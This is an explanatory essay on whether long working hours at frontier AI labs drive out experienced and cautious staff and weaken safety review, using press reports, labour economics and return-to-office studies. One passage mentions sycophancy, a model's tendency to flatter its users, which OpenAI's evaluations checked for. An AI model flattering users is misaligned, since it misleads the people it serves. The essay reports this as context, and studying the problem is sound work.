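# How overwork at AI labs affects who stays and how well safety work is done

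## Working hours and safety work at AI labs

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025, journalists have reported very long working weeks at several of these labs, up to 100 hours for some researchers. Such hours may harm employees' health. They may also affect safety, because the labs rely on their own employees to test their models for dangerous abilities.

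Every lab has an hours norm, the working time it expects of its staff, whether or not it is written down. The concern is that a demanding norm deters some applicants and drives out some employees, especially senior people and caregiving staff, meaning those with regular responsibility for children or for ill, disabled or elderly relatives. The remaining staff would then be less experienced and more willing to take risks. Safety work would suffer because it depends on people who tend to worry and who remember what has gone wrong before.

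Any of these steps could be false even if the others are true. Employees may leave over pay or company politics rather than hours. Those who leave may be no more cautious than those who stay. A lab might also make up for lost experience with good records and better tools. An argument can be doubtful even when each step is plausible. If three independent steps each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about one in three.

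### What safety review involves

Safety review is the testing, analysis and decisions by which a lab judges whether a model is safe enough to train further, use or release. Outsiders know an unusual amount about OpenAI's review of GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 from a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI's preparedness team tested the model for catastrophic risk, which the company defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. The team scheduled human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and began dry runs a few weeks before the launch date. Where risks looked high enough, the company's rules also called for outside auditors and for evaluators with doctorates in biology. A Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of the results and advised the company's leaders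 on whether anything had to change. The leaders had agreed that if the tests turned up something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already examined.

Some safety work is less formal. In a post on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, OpenAI described safety evaluations that could block a launch, mostly focused on misuse by malicious users. It also described "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spent substantial time with each new model to catch problems that automated tests might miss. OpenAI said these checks involved "an element of judgment and taste". They are the part of safety review most vulnerable to the loss of experienced staff, because that kind of judgment is hard to pass on in writing.

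A lab's safety capacity is its ability to do safety work well. This takes enough people with the right skills and experience. They need time, and enough standing in the company that a bad safety result can delay a launch.

### Selection and fatigue

Long hours can reduce safety capacity through fatigue effects, where people work less well because they are tired, and selection effects, where the workforce changes because of who joins and who leaves. The two call for different evidence and different remedies. For example, an experienced reviewer with a small child might overlook an odd result in a test log at midnight, in a fourth consecutive 80-hour week. This would be a fatigue effect, and time off would have helped. If the reviewer had already resigned, a well-rested successor might overlook the same result because they had never seen one like it. This would be a selection effect, and giving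 the successor time off would not have helped.

Longer hours can also increase the amount of safety work a team does, at least for a time. A team that works 70 hours in the week before a launch will probably run more tests than it would in 40. Overwork therefore harms safety overall only if the losses from tiredness and departures outweigh the gains from the extra hours.

The most specific report of a safety team's hours concerns GPT-4o. In *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) cite a source familiar with the launch who said that teams had nine days for the safety assessment and worked days of 20 hours or more to finish it. OpenAI had set the launch for 13 May, one day before a Google conference at which it expected rival announcements. The safety teams asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. Murati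 had sometimes delayed earlier launches when asked, but this time said that the date could not move. The 20-hour figure comes from one anonymous source and more likely describes the worst days than all nine, since it would leave at most four hours a day for sleep and everything else.

It is uncertain whether the reviewers of GPT-4o made a mistake, or whether fatigue caused it if they did. According to the same source, a safety researcher found after the launch that the model might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds, where the company had rated it "medium". OpenAI had said that it would not release a model with a "high" rating. The company replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the original rating was right. Even if the rating was wrong, nine days might have been too few for a rested team as well. A representative of the preparedness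 team told the Washington Post that the tests took a single week, which was "squeezed" but sufficient, and that the team said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. The long days also came from a launch date rather than a year-round norm, which makes them a weaker reason to resign than a permanent schedule of long days would be.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the open Olmo models, writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that deep burnout worsens both writing and the "ability to spot technical dead ends", and that overwork pushes people toward narrower, less creative approaches. This is one person's first-hand account, and it concerns building models rather than reviewing them. Still, noticing that a line of research leads nowhere and noticing that a test result looks wrong are similar skills.

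### Reported hours at the labs

Most of what the public knows about working hours at AI labs comes from three pieces of journalism: a Wired story from summer 2025, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2025, and a set of BBC interviews from August 2026. Other outlets repeated all three widely, which makes the evidence look broader than it is.

The highest figures come from the Journal's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025), which reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. A 100-hour week means more than 14 hours a day with no day off. Several of the researchers compared their circumstances to war. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* quotes two of those who spoke under their own names. Josh Batson of Anthropic described trying to fit 20 years of scientific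 progress into two. Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said that everyone was working all the time and that there seemed to be no "natural stopping point".

That headline goes further than the Journal's story did. Top researchers and executives are a small part of a lab's staff, and Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) treated the same story as evidence about "a certain coterie" of sought-after experts, some with seven-figure pay. The Journal gave no average for a whole lab and didn't say whether the people who run safety tests work as much as those experts or closer to an ordinary week.

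Many of the Journal's interviewees said that the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, but they also said repeatedly that they worked these hours by choice. This is a real objection to calling the hours a norm, since a norm implies that other people expect them. Lambert attributes the hours to the best researchers' feeling that they must do the work or fall behind. If so, each person does choose the hours, but they still resemble a requirement because anyone who goes home at six is competing with colleagues who stay.

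The BBC's interviews suggest more direct pressure. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) relays the account of a former OpenAI technical employee who worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025. The employee described regular "crisis meetings", weekend work, and harsh performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. A former Meta employee said the company moved people onto AI projects and that anyone who refused had to quit. Meta has reportedly softened that practice since. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta declined to comment.

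The 90-hour figure comes from the same interviews, though the retellings differ slightly. TechSpot writes that major development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic can last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work per week. Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* reports that the pushes last several weeks and that some employees work more than 90 hours within a seven-day period, which could mean only one such week in a long push. The second reading is safer. Neither schedule would break American federal law, which doesn't limit weekly hours for workers aged 16 and over.

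Leaders of AI companies rarely give a figure for working hours, but Google co-founder Sergey Brin did in February 2025. He recommended that staff working on Gemini, the company's family of AI models, come to the office at least every weekday, and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity (Nolan, 2025, *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed*). Sixty hours is a long week by most standards, but much shorter than those reported in the Journal.

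All of these hours are as people recalled them to a reporter, most of them anonymously. Nobody has published time records, and there appears to be no public survey of working hours at any frontier lab, let alone of its safety teams. Some accounts may also be exaggerated. Lambert calls plenty of the talk about extreme schedules "performative flexing", while insisting that enough of it is real. The reports agree well enough to make weeks of 60 to 80 hours believable for many technical staff, with higher peaks before launches, but they don't show how common such weeks are.

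### Rest weeks and other evidence

Some evidence suggests milder conditions. OpenAI closed for a week in July 2025 so that all staff could "recharge", though Firstpost reported that executives would keep working. Gizmodo interpreted the closure as an attempt to compete with Meta for talent, not as a wellness measure. Futurism reported that Meta had just hired at least eight OpenAI researchers, and cited Wired's sources as saying that OpenAI employees often worked up to 80 hours a week.

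Whatever the motive, one free week in a year of 80-hour weeks lowers the average only to about 78.5 hours. It may well reduce fatigue for a while, but it changes very little for an employee who has to collect a child from nursery every evening, so it probably has little effect on who stays. OpenAI has also encouraged other companies to try a four-day week without cutting pay. The former employee who spoke to the BBC said that OpenAI did not try one itself while they worked there.

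This employee now works 50 to 60 hours a week, outside sprints, at another AI startup. This is only one case, but it shows that hours differ between employers in the field and that someone who tires of a lab can leave and still work in AI.

Surveys of the wider technology industry cover strain better than hours. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) found that the share of respondents with significant burnout had risen from 44.7% to 55.7% in a year, and that 46% worried about getting trapped in an unsustainable pace. It also found that founders were the happiest people in tech and that small companies were the best places to work. Neither is known for short working days, so hours alone do not determine how people feel about a job. Manager quality was the strongest driver of burnout in the survey. The respondents came from across the industry, and conditions at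 AI labs may be better or worse.

There is little sign so far that AI tools shorten the working week. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed hundreds of employees at a technology company for eight months, according to Asia Business Daily. Employees who used AI worked faster, but they took on a wider range of tasks and worked longer each day, partly because they had to keep checking its output.

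### The 996 schedule at startups

The labs' norms are mostly unwritten, but smaller AI companies have been more explicit. Many have borrowed the Chinese term "996", which means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry declared the practice illegal in 2021. Rilla, a New York AI startup, tells people in its job advertisements not to apply unless they are excited about working about 70 hours a week in person. Its head of growth said that nearly all of its 80 employees kept a 996 schedule. Another startup, Sonatic, advertised a job with on-site work seven days a week and free housing.

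Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, gives more examples of long hours. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, expects more than 80 hours a week, and its chief executive wrote that the company says so openly when hiring. Orosz also lists two frontier labs: Google's AI unit, for Brin's remark about 60 hours, and xAI, where an engineer described the team as "grinding in the office day and night". The xAI example is one engineer's remark, and a company's most vocal employees may not be typical.

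Spending data provide evidence about working hours that does not rely on what people say about them. Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025) compared corporate card transactions for restaurants, delivery and takeaway food from January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. Among San Francisco businesses, the share of this spending that fell between Saturday noon and midnight had clearly risen, which had not happened in earlier years. The rise in New York was about a quarter as large. The increase appeared across sectors, not only in software, although Ramp's customers lean toward technology-minded firms. Meals are a rough proxy for work, and the data do not separate AI labs from other businesses, but they make it harder to dismiss the whole trend as boasting.

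Some employers now use 996 as a recruitment filter, according to KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*. Orosz says such a filter removes people who have family duties, live far from the office, or want time for other things. Orosz adds that young professionals without families may be comfortable with the hours for years, and that most people would accept one to three years of 80-hour weeks for the prospect of leaving with $10 million.

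## How an hours norm sorts people at hiring and resignation

An hours norm can change who works at a lab when people decide whether to apply, when the lab chooses among applicants, when it promotes staff, and when employees decide whether to resign. The application stage is the hardest to study because people who never apply, such as a parent who reads an advertisement like Rilla's and looks elsewhere, leave no record. Orosz reports similarly blunt job descriptions at Lovable, which makes an AI tool for building software and asks for "Long hours, high pace". The founder of Icon, an advertising company, wrote that it hires only top engineers "with no life".

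In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a general theory of this kind of sorting, the attraction-selection-attrition cycle. People seek out employers whose staff seem similar to them, employers pick applicants who seem to fit, and those who fit badly leave. Over time the people in an organisation become more alike.

Bretz, Ash and Dreher's *Do People Make the Place?* tested the attraction step by giving subjects job offers from two organisations and recording which one each person accepted. People who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which gave the theory only weak support. Other research gives more support to the broader claim that organisations grow more homogeneous. Even so, a demanding norm might attract more ambitious people without much changing the mix of other traits, including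 caution.

### Hours as a screen for motivation

Economists have tried to explain why an employer would ask for longer hours than either side wants. Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, imagined a production line whose workers share the reward for their total output. As Rebitzer and Taylor explain the model, the employer cannot tell which workers are inclined to work hard and pays everyone the same, so the hard workers subsidise the rest. The employer can fix this by running the line at a speed that is uncomfortable for hard workers but worse for the others, who then go elsewhere.

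Everyone who remains then works harder than they would like. All the employers would gain if they slowed their assembly lines together, but an employer that slowed its line alone would fill up with people looking for an easier job.

*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) applied the idea to large American law firms. Partners in these firms share the profits, so each partner loses money when another one slacks. They therefore want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who will keep working hard after they become partners. Nobody can observe that inclination directly, but the firm records every associate's billable hours. Associates who want to become partners therefore work long hours for years to show that they have it.

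Researchers surveyed associates and partners at two large East Coast firms. Most associates said they would prefer shorter hours with correspondingly lower pay, but their willingness to cut back depended on what other associates did. Partners treated long hours as a sign of motivation when deciding on promotions. Bleakley (1997) reports in *Observations* that partners said the quality of an associate's work mattered most. But quality is hard to judge, and about a third of partners considered hours a very important indicator of it. Associates believed hours mattered more than anything else.

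These are stated preferences from two firms in the 1990s. The link between hours and reward may also weaken at senior levels. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports a more recent survey of more than 1,700 partners, in which billable hours alone did not predict higher pay. Pay was more closely linked to the business partners brought in and the rates they charged. But the survey covered only people who had already made partner, so it is weak evidence of how firms choose whom to promote.

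AI labs resemble law firms in that many employees benefit when their colleagues work hard, because they own shares in the lab. But a lab can read a researcher's code and papers, so it may have less need to judge quality by hours worked. There seems to be no public evidence on how much hours count in labs' promotion decisions. The associates' answers suggest that AI researchers who choose to work 80 hours a week might still prefer that everyone worked 55.

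Where hours do count toward promotion, they may also change how people spend their time. Rebitzer and Taylor describe a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one. If effort on one task replaces effort on the other, any bonus for the measured task leads the worker to drop the unmeasured one entirely. Real employees are less extreme, but a safety reviewer who wants a promotion still has a reason to run many visible tests late into the evening, and less reason to spend two quiet days on one odd result. If the lab promotes reviewers who work this way, they end up deciding which results deserve attention.

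Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, offer a different explanation for long hours. They point out that nobody resigns in the 1996 model, because lawyers with similar tastes choose the same firms from the start and every associate becomes a partner. In their own model, all workers dislike extra work equally, and nobody knows at first who has the talent to lead. Firms assign heavy workloads because they discover more talented people when recruits take on more tasks. Recruits who don't show that talent no longer have a reason to put up with the hours, and most leave.

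Barlevy and Neal support this with data on lawyers who had spent about ten years in private firms. Those who left private practice, or left the partnership track within it, cut their hours significantly even though their hourly wages often rose. If labs use long hours in the same way, the hours remove people who turn out to be less suited to senior roles. Caution among staff would then decline only if cautious people did worse during this trial period, for example because the lab rewarded finishing models more than finding problems.

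### Jobs that pay extra for long hours

Pay can sort people even when nobody is using hours as a test. *A Grand Gender Convergence* (Goldin, 2014) showed that some occupations pay disproportionately for long hours, so someone working 70 hours a week earns far more than twice as much as someone working 35. In Goldin's model, an employee who works a fraction λ of full time produces λ × k, where k is output per unit of time. At or below some threshold of λ, output drops to λ × k × (1 − δ), where δ is the penalty for being away too much. For example, if full time is 60 hours and the penalty is 20% for anyone who works 50 hours or fewer, an employee who works 45 hours works 75% of full time but produces and earns only 60% of the full-time amount.

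The penalty is larger when one employee can't easily take over from another. If a lawyer has spent months learning about a client, passing that knowledge to a colleague takes a lot of time, so the firm wants the same person available all the time. Goldin found that among University of Michigan law graduates 15 years after their degree, those who worked 10% more hours a week earned about 14% more a year, or closer to 12% more after adjusting for job tenure and career breaks. Five years after the degree, pay did not rise by a larger percentage than hours.

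Pharmacists show the opposite pattern. Drugs are standardised and computer records are shared, so any pharmacist can serve any customer, and their pay rises almost in proportion to their hours. More than 40% of female pharmacists with children work part-time from their early thirties to about 50, and few take long breaks. When shorter hours carry no penalty, parents tend to work less instead of leaving.

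Goldin's results give some reason to doubt that AI labs work like law firms. In data from 2009 to 2011, pay in technology and science jobs was among the most proportional to hours of all well-paid occupations, and the work involved less time pressure and more independence than business or law. But those figures describe ordinary engineers long before the current race between labs. Jobs that pay a premium for long hours have also become more common over the past four decades, according to *Nonlinear Occupations and Female Labor Supply Over Time*.

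Safety review could be hard or easy to hand over, depending on how well the team keeps records. A reviewer halfway through an investigation shortly before a launch is about as hard to replace as a lawyer in the middle of a trial. But if the team writes down its methods and keeps its test logs in order, a colleague can take over at the end of the day, and the lab loses less by employing people who can't work late.

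### A rule for staying

Barlevy and Neal write a worker's payoff as income minus a cost that rises faster and faster as the workload grows. Two additions turn this into a simple rule for when an employee stays:

pay + mission − personal cost of hours > best outside offer

Mission is the value an employee places on the work, apart from the pay. The outside offer is the value of the employee's best alternative, such as another job or time at home, minus the cost of that alternative's hours. All four quantities have to be in the same unit, such as dollars a year.

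A norm of longer hours changes the decision to stay or leave only for people who are already fairly close to leaving. Someone whose job is worth a million dollars a year more to them than the alternative will probably stay through almost any schedule. High pay can therefore hide the effect of hours on resignations for a long time, until the share price falls or a rival makes a comparable offer.

Each additional hour of work is a greater burden for carers because they start with less free time. Two reviewers might each sleep eight hours a night and spend two hours a day on meals and other necessities, which leaves 98 hours a week. One of them also has 25 hours a week of caring duties that nobody else can take on. When the norm rises from 50 hours to 70, weekly free time falls from 48 hours to 28 for the reviewer without caring duties and from 23 to 3 for the carer.

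How much harder the longer norm is on the carer than on the colleague depends on how strain rises with hours. If strain grows with the square of the hours committed to work and care together, the longer norm adds about 1.4 times as much strain for the carer as for the colleague. If strain is inversely proportional to free time, it adds about 20 times as much. The norm is harder on the carer whenever each extra hour adds more strain than the last. Well-paid staff can reduce the strain by hiring nannies and cleaners, but some care is hard to buy, such as sitting with a dying parent.

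Goldin's data on University of Chicago business graduates are consistent with this. Women who were still working a year after a first birth had reduced their hours by 17%. Three to four years after the birth, the reduction was 24%, and later children did not explain the difference. Goldin suggests that some mothers try to keep up their old pace and eventually find it unworkable. If so, a lab that looks only at the first year after a birth will underestimate the effect of its hours norm.

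The rule also gives some reason to expect senior staff to leave sooner, because they usually have better outside offers and long hours do less for their careers. Gicheva (2013), in *Working Long Hours and Early Career Outcomes in the High-End Labor Market*, studied how hours worked early in a career affect later success. Rebitzer and Taylor summarise an earlier version of the study, which followed people who had taken a business school admissions test. Among those who worked at least 48 hours a week when young, longer hours were associated with faster wage growth afterwards, but there was no relationship below 48 hours. A 25-year-old can treat an 80-hour week partly as an investment, while a 50-year-old with an established reputation has fewer years to benefit from it. However, senior staff may have larger shareholdings that keep them in place, so this prediction is not firm.

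Employees' commitment to the mission could weaken this argument. Those who worry about dangerous AI may value a lab's safety work most, and may put up with longer hours for its sake. Long hours would then drive out the less worried staff first.

### Cognition's offer to Windsurf staff

Sorting is easier to see when an employer changes the terms of a job all at once. When Safelite, an American company that installs windscreens, began paying workers for each piece of work, many worked faster. Some who disliked the new terms left, and people who liked them joined, as Rebitzer and Taylor report from a study by Edward Lazear.

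In August 2025 Cognition, the maker of Devin, did something similar with hours. On 14 July it had agreed to buy Windsurf, a rival maker of coding tools. Google had just hired away Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and its research leads in a $2.4 billion deal (Shibu, *‘We Don’t Believe in Work-Life Balance’*, 2025). Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, wrote in *Cognition’s acquisition of Windsurf* (2025) that the new staff were "some of the best talent in our industry" and that their team would continue as before for the time being.

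About three weeks after acquiring Windsurf, Cognition laid off 30 of the startup's employees and offered the remaining 200 or so a buyout of nine months' salary, The Information reported. Those who stayed would be expected to work six days and 80 hours a week, according to Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025). Jeff Wang, who led Windsurf after the deal, told Axios that the company needed a startup mentality to beat much richer rivals, and that with nine months of pay on offer "it's not like we're doing a negative thing".

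In terms of the staying rule, Cognition made the hours more burdensome and leaving more valuable at the same time. An employee who found a new job within three months would come out six months' salary ahead. The offer also screened people better than ordinary resignation does, because it gave those who were merely unenthusiastic a good reason to go. Wu acknowledged in a public post, quoted by Orosz, that Windsurf's employees "didn't expect to join Cognition". They had chosen Windsurf and then had to decide again under Cognition's norm, whereas Cognition's own recruits knew about the hours before they accepted.

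Cognition's buyout shows that an AI company will pay employees to leave if they don't accept its 80-hour weeks. But Cognition is a coding company, not a frontier lab, and the buyout tested only willingness to work those hours, so it isn't evidence that the people who left were more cautious about risk than those who stayed.

### How much sorting changes average caution

A short formula connects staying rates to the average caution of the people who remain:

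change in average caution = covariance of staying with caution ÷ average staying rate

The covariance between staying and caution is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is negative if more cautious people are less likely to stay and zero if caution makes no difference. The formula is exact as long as nobody's caution changes. The average caution of stayers is the average of staying times caution, divided by the average staying rate. Subtracting the original average caution gives the covariance divided by the average staying rate.

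Suppose a lab has 100 safety reviewers, 40 of whom count as more cautious by some agreed measure. Each year 70% of the cautious reviewers and 85% of the others stay. After one year, 28 cautious reviewers and 51 others remain, so the cautious share has fallen from 40% to 35.4%.

The formula gives the same answer. Cautious reviewers score 1 and all others score 0, so average caution is 0.40. Multiplying that by the average staying rate of 0.79 gives 0.316. The average of staying times caution is 0.28, so the covariance is 0.28 − 0.316 = −0.036. Dividing this by 0.79 gives a fall of 4.6 percentage points in the share of cautious reviewers, from 40% to 35.4%.

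The lab then replaces the 21 people who left. If 40% of the new hires are cautious, the cautious share of staff recovers to 36.4%, but it falls again the following year because cautious staff keep leaving faster. It reaches about 30% after four years and eventually settles at 25%, where the lab hires as many cautious people each year as it loses. If the hours norm also puts off cautious applicants, so that only 30% of hires are cautious, the share settles at about 17.6%.

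| Cautious staff who stay each year | Other staff who stay each year | Cautious share of hires | Long-run cautious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 79% | 40% | 40% |
| 79% | 79% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 85% | 40% | 25% |
| 70% | 85% | 30% | 17.6% |

If cautious and less cautious reviewers stay at the same rate, and the hours norm doesn't affect who is hired, turnover doesn't change the mix of the team. A lab that lost a fifth of its reviewers to exhaustion every year would lose experience, but the team would not become less cautious.

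If headcount is constant, the long-run odds that a reviewer is cautious equal the odds among new hires times the ratio of other staff's leaving rate to cautious staff's. In the example, the odds among hires are 40 to 60 and cautious staff leave at twice the rate of the others, so the odds halve to 20 to 60, a share of 25%. Annual leaving rates of 6% for cautious staff and 3% for the others would lead to the same share, but it would take about 14 years to get halfway there, compared with two and a half years in the example. A lab that is growing quickly ends up closer to the mix of its new hires.

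The example overstates the loss of caution because it assumes that long hours push out cautious people directly. In practice, long hours push out people who lack time, and caution falls only to the extent that those people are more cautious than their colleagues. Suppose 40 of the 100 reviewers are carers, 70% of carers and 85% of the others stay each year, and 52% of carers are cautious compared with 32% of the others. The team again starts 40% cautious, and after one year the share is 39.1%. In the long run, carers drop from 40% of the team to 25%, but the cautious share falls only to 37%, provided that new carers and non-carers are as cautious as the old ones.

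A large loss of carers can therefore reduce caution only slightly. The effect would be large only if the people who leave were much more cautious than those who stay, or if the norm drove out several overlapping groups that are all more cautious than average.

### When the people who stay change

The formula is one part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. The second part accounts for changes in the individuals themselves, which at a lab means employees adapting to the culture.

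Adaptation can look just like selection from the outside. If three of the 28 cautious reviewers in the example came to share their colleagues' more relaxed view of risk, the cautious share of stayers would fall from 35.4% to 31.6% without anyone else resigning. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, model a related process in which contact with co-workers changes workers' motivation. In their model, workers can become more or less motivated by the work itself, depending on how employers reward people and where the society starts.

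Selection and adaptation may also reinforce each other. Each time a cautious reviewer leaves, caution becomes a little more unusual, and the cautious reviewers who remain may find it harder to keep objecting in meetings. Reviewers can also adapt by becoming more careful, for instance after a bad launch. A lab could separate selection from adaptation by asking its reviewers the same questions about risk every year and comparing the answers of those who stayed with their own earlier answers.

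## Which employees leave when job demands rise

The best evidence on who leaves when a job becomes more demanding comes from companies that ordered staff back to the office after the pandemic. Like Cognition's offer to Windsurf staff, these orders changed the terms of a job on a known date, and online career profiles show who left afterwards. But an office mandate is only a proxy for an expectation of long hours, because it restricts where people work, and to some extent when, without necessarily lengthening the working week.

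### Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX

*Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright, 2026, accepted at the *Review of Economics and Statistics*) studies three companies that issued return-to-office mandates in 2022. Microsoft required staff to spend half their working time in the office, Apple one day a week, and SpaceX 40 hours a week. None had layoffs in the two quarters before its mandate or the quarter after it, so layoffs don't distort the results.

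The researchers used career records from People Data Labs, which combines public profiles with data from its business clients. The records covered an estimated 42% of Microsoft's American workforce, 29% of Apple's and 24% of SpaceX's. They included each person's tenure at the company and the level of their job title.

The researchers compared Microsoft with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other companies that closely matches Microsoft before the mandate. Comparing Microsoft only with its own past would mislead, because a company's mix of staff also changes for other reasons, such as the arrival of new graduates in June. Suppose median tenure is 900 days at the company under study, 1,000 days at company A and 800 days at company B. An equal mix of A and B matches the company under study. If A's median later rises to 1,020 days and B's to 820, the expected median for the company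 under study is 920 days. If its actual median after the mandate is 880 days, the estimated effect is a fall of 40 days.

Van Dijcke and colleagues made this kind of prediction for the whole range of staff, from the newest to nearly the longest-serving:

predicted tenure at percentile q = sum of (each company's weight × its tenure at percentile q)

The researchers weighted 31 comparison companies to best reproduce Microsoft's tenure in the two quarters before the mandate, then kept the weights fixed. Amazon, Autodesk and Dell received the largest weights. The method assumes that Microsoft would have continued to resemble this mix without the mandate, which nobody can check directly.

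To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison company as if it had issued the mandate. The p-value is the share of the 32 companies whose gap was at least as large as Microsoft's, after adjusting for how well the method fitted each company before the mandate. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1 in 32, or about 0.03.

In the quarter after the mandate, tenure among Microsoft's longer-serving staff was about two months shorter than predicted. The share of staff with titles below the "senior" level was about 1.7 percentage points higher than predicted. The other two companies also shifted toward junior titles:

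| Company | Office time required | Shift toward junior titles | p-value, titles | p-value, tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | One day a week | Up to 2 points | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Microsoft | Half of working time | About 1.7 points | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| SpaceX | 40 hours a week | Up to 5 points | 0.046 | 0.04 |

For Apple and SpaceX, the tenure test compares five-year bands because the researchers had too few records to match tenure day by day. SpaceX had the strictest rule and the largest shift, as one would expect if harsher demands push out more senior staff. But three companies are too few to establish that pattern, and the evidence for Apple is weak.

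### Who left Microsoft

A workforce can become more junior because senior people leave or because junior people join. To separate the two, Van Dijcke and colleagues looked at both the people who left Microsoft and the people it hired. On average, leavers had worked there 110.8 days longer than the synthetic control predicted (p = 0.032), a difference of about an eighth of the median tenure before the mandate (884 days). They found no significant change in the seniority of new hires.

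The share of leavers with "senior" titles or higher was 8.4 points above the prediction, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.097). The share with titles above "senior" hardly changed. The additional leavers therefore seem to have been mostly experienced individual contributors, not directors or executives. At a lab, the equivalent might be a reviewer who has tested several generations of models but doesn't run the team.

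The researchers did not detect a change in the total number of departures. They concluded that junior staff stayed at higher rates after the mandate, which offset the senior departures. The raw figures are consistent with this. People with less than a year at Microsoft fell from 29.9% of leavers to 22.4%, while people with at least five years rose only from 15.2% to 15.9%. One possible reason is that junior staff learn more from sitting near their colleagues. Long hours might have a similar effect, because they do more for the careers of younger employees.

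The finding on total departures is imprecise, however. About 1.6% of Microsoft's staff left each month, and the study could have missed a change of up to roughly 1.5 percentage points, enough to nearly double the departure rate.

A rough calculation suggests that the change in who left explains only part of the fall in the senior share of Microsoft's staff. About 5% of staff left in a quarter. If the senior share of those leavers rose by 8.4 points, the senior share of the remaining staff would fall by only about half a point, compared with the estimated 1.7 points. The rest could reflect hiring, promotions or statistical error. In June 2022, 62.6% of Microsoft's new hires were at entry level, compared with 46.4% in the synthetic control, although chance could have produced a gap that large.

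By the same arithmetic, an extra 110.8 days of tenure among leavers would reduce the average tenure of the remaining staff by about six days in that quarter. A single mandate of this kind would leave most of a company's experience in place. A permanent hours norm could have a larger effect if it caused the same kinds of people to leave every quarter, but the study covers only one quarter after each mandate.

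Microsoft disputes the finding and told Ars Technica that an earlier version of the study did not match its internal data, according to Kowatek's *Companies issuing RTO mandates “lose their best talent”*. Microsoft has complete personnel records, which the researchers lacked, but it also has a stake in the result.

### Departures depend on the alternatives

Van Dijcke and colleagues found no sign that people who left Microsoft after the mandate were more likely to become unemployed or take a lower-ranked job. A larger share than predicted went to established companies instead of startups. The people who left seem to have had good alternatives, partly because Microsoft acted early and many other technology companies still allowed remote work.

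The researchers repeated the analysis for Amazon and Google, which issued their mandates in 2023, and found no significant change in tenure or titles at either company. By then jobs were scarcer and more employers required attendance. Amazon had also announced 27,000 layoffs in the preceding months and Google 12,000, which might have changed the workforce before the mandates took effect. The results therefore can't show whether senior staff wanted to stay, couldn't find a better job, or had already been laid off.

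Experienced AI researchers have had unusually good outside offers, as Meta's recruitment of OpenAI staff in 2025 showed. In that respect they are more like Microsoft's staff in 2022 than Google's in 2023. But if every lab adopted the same long hours, tired staff could no longer get shorter hours by changing labs, and would have to accept the schedule or leave frontier work.

### Mandates at 54 companies

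*Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study with less detail about each company. It uses the LinkedIn profiles of more than three million workers to track departures before and after 54 large technology and finance companies announced mandates between 2020 and 2023.

Enterprise Engagement Alliance's *Return-to-Office Mandates Cause Brain Drain, Study Finds* reports that turnover rose by 13–14% after the mandates. The study calculated turnover by dividing the number of people who left in each period by the headcount at the start, then adjusting for the national average turnover rate. The increase is relative, so if 5% of staff normally left each quarter, a 14% rise would bring the figure to 5.7%, or seven more departures for every 1,000 employees.

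Kowatek reports no significant rise in turnover in any of the five quarters before the announcements, which makes it less likely that the companies were already losing more people when they issued the mandates. But some of the mandates came during the layoffs of late 2022 and 2023, and LinkedIn profiles don't show whether someone who left a job resigned, so the estimate may include some dismissals.

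Turnover rose more among women, managers and highly skilled staff than among their colleagues. *Return-to-Office Policies Spark Talent Exodus In Premier Firms* (Tsipursky, 2025) reports increases of 20% for women, 7% for men, 18% for skilled staff and almost 19% for senior managers. The figures for women and men agree with Ding and colleagues' own statement that the increase for women was nearly three times that for men.

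Black Enterprise quotes Mark Ma, one of the researchers, as saying that skilled employees were 77% more likely to leave after a mandate than less skilled ones, and senior employees 36% more likely than junior ones. These figures may compare the increases in turnover, not the turnover rates. If so, the 18% increase for skilled employees would imply an increase of about 10% for less skilled ones.

The study measured skill by how many skills people listed on LinkedIn. This is a rough measure because people looking for a new job have more reason to fill in their profiles. Job titles are less affected by this problem, so the finding about managers is more convincing.

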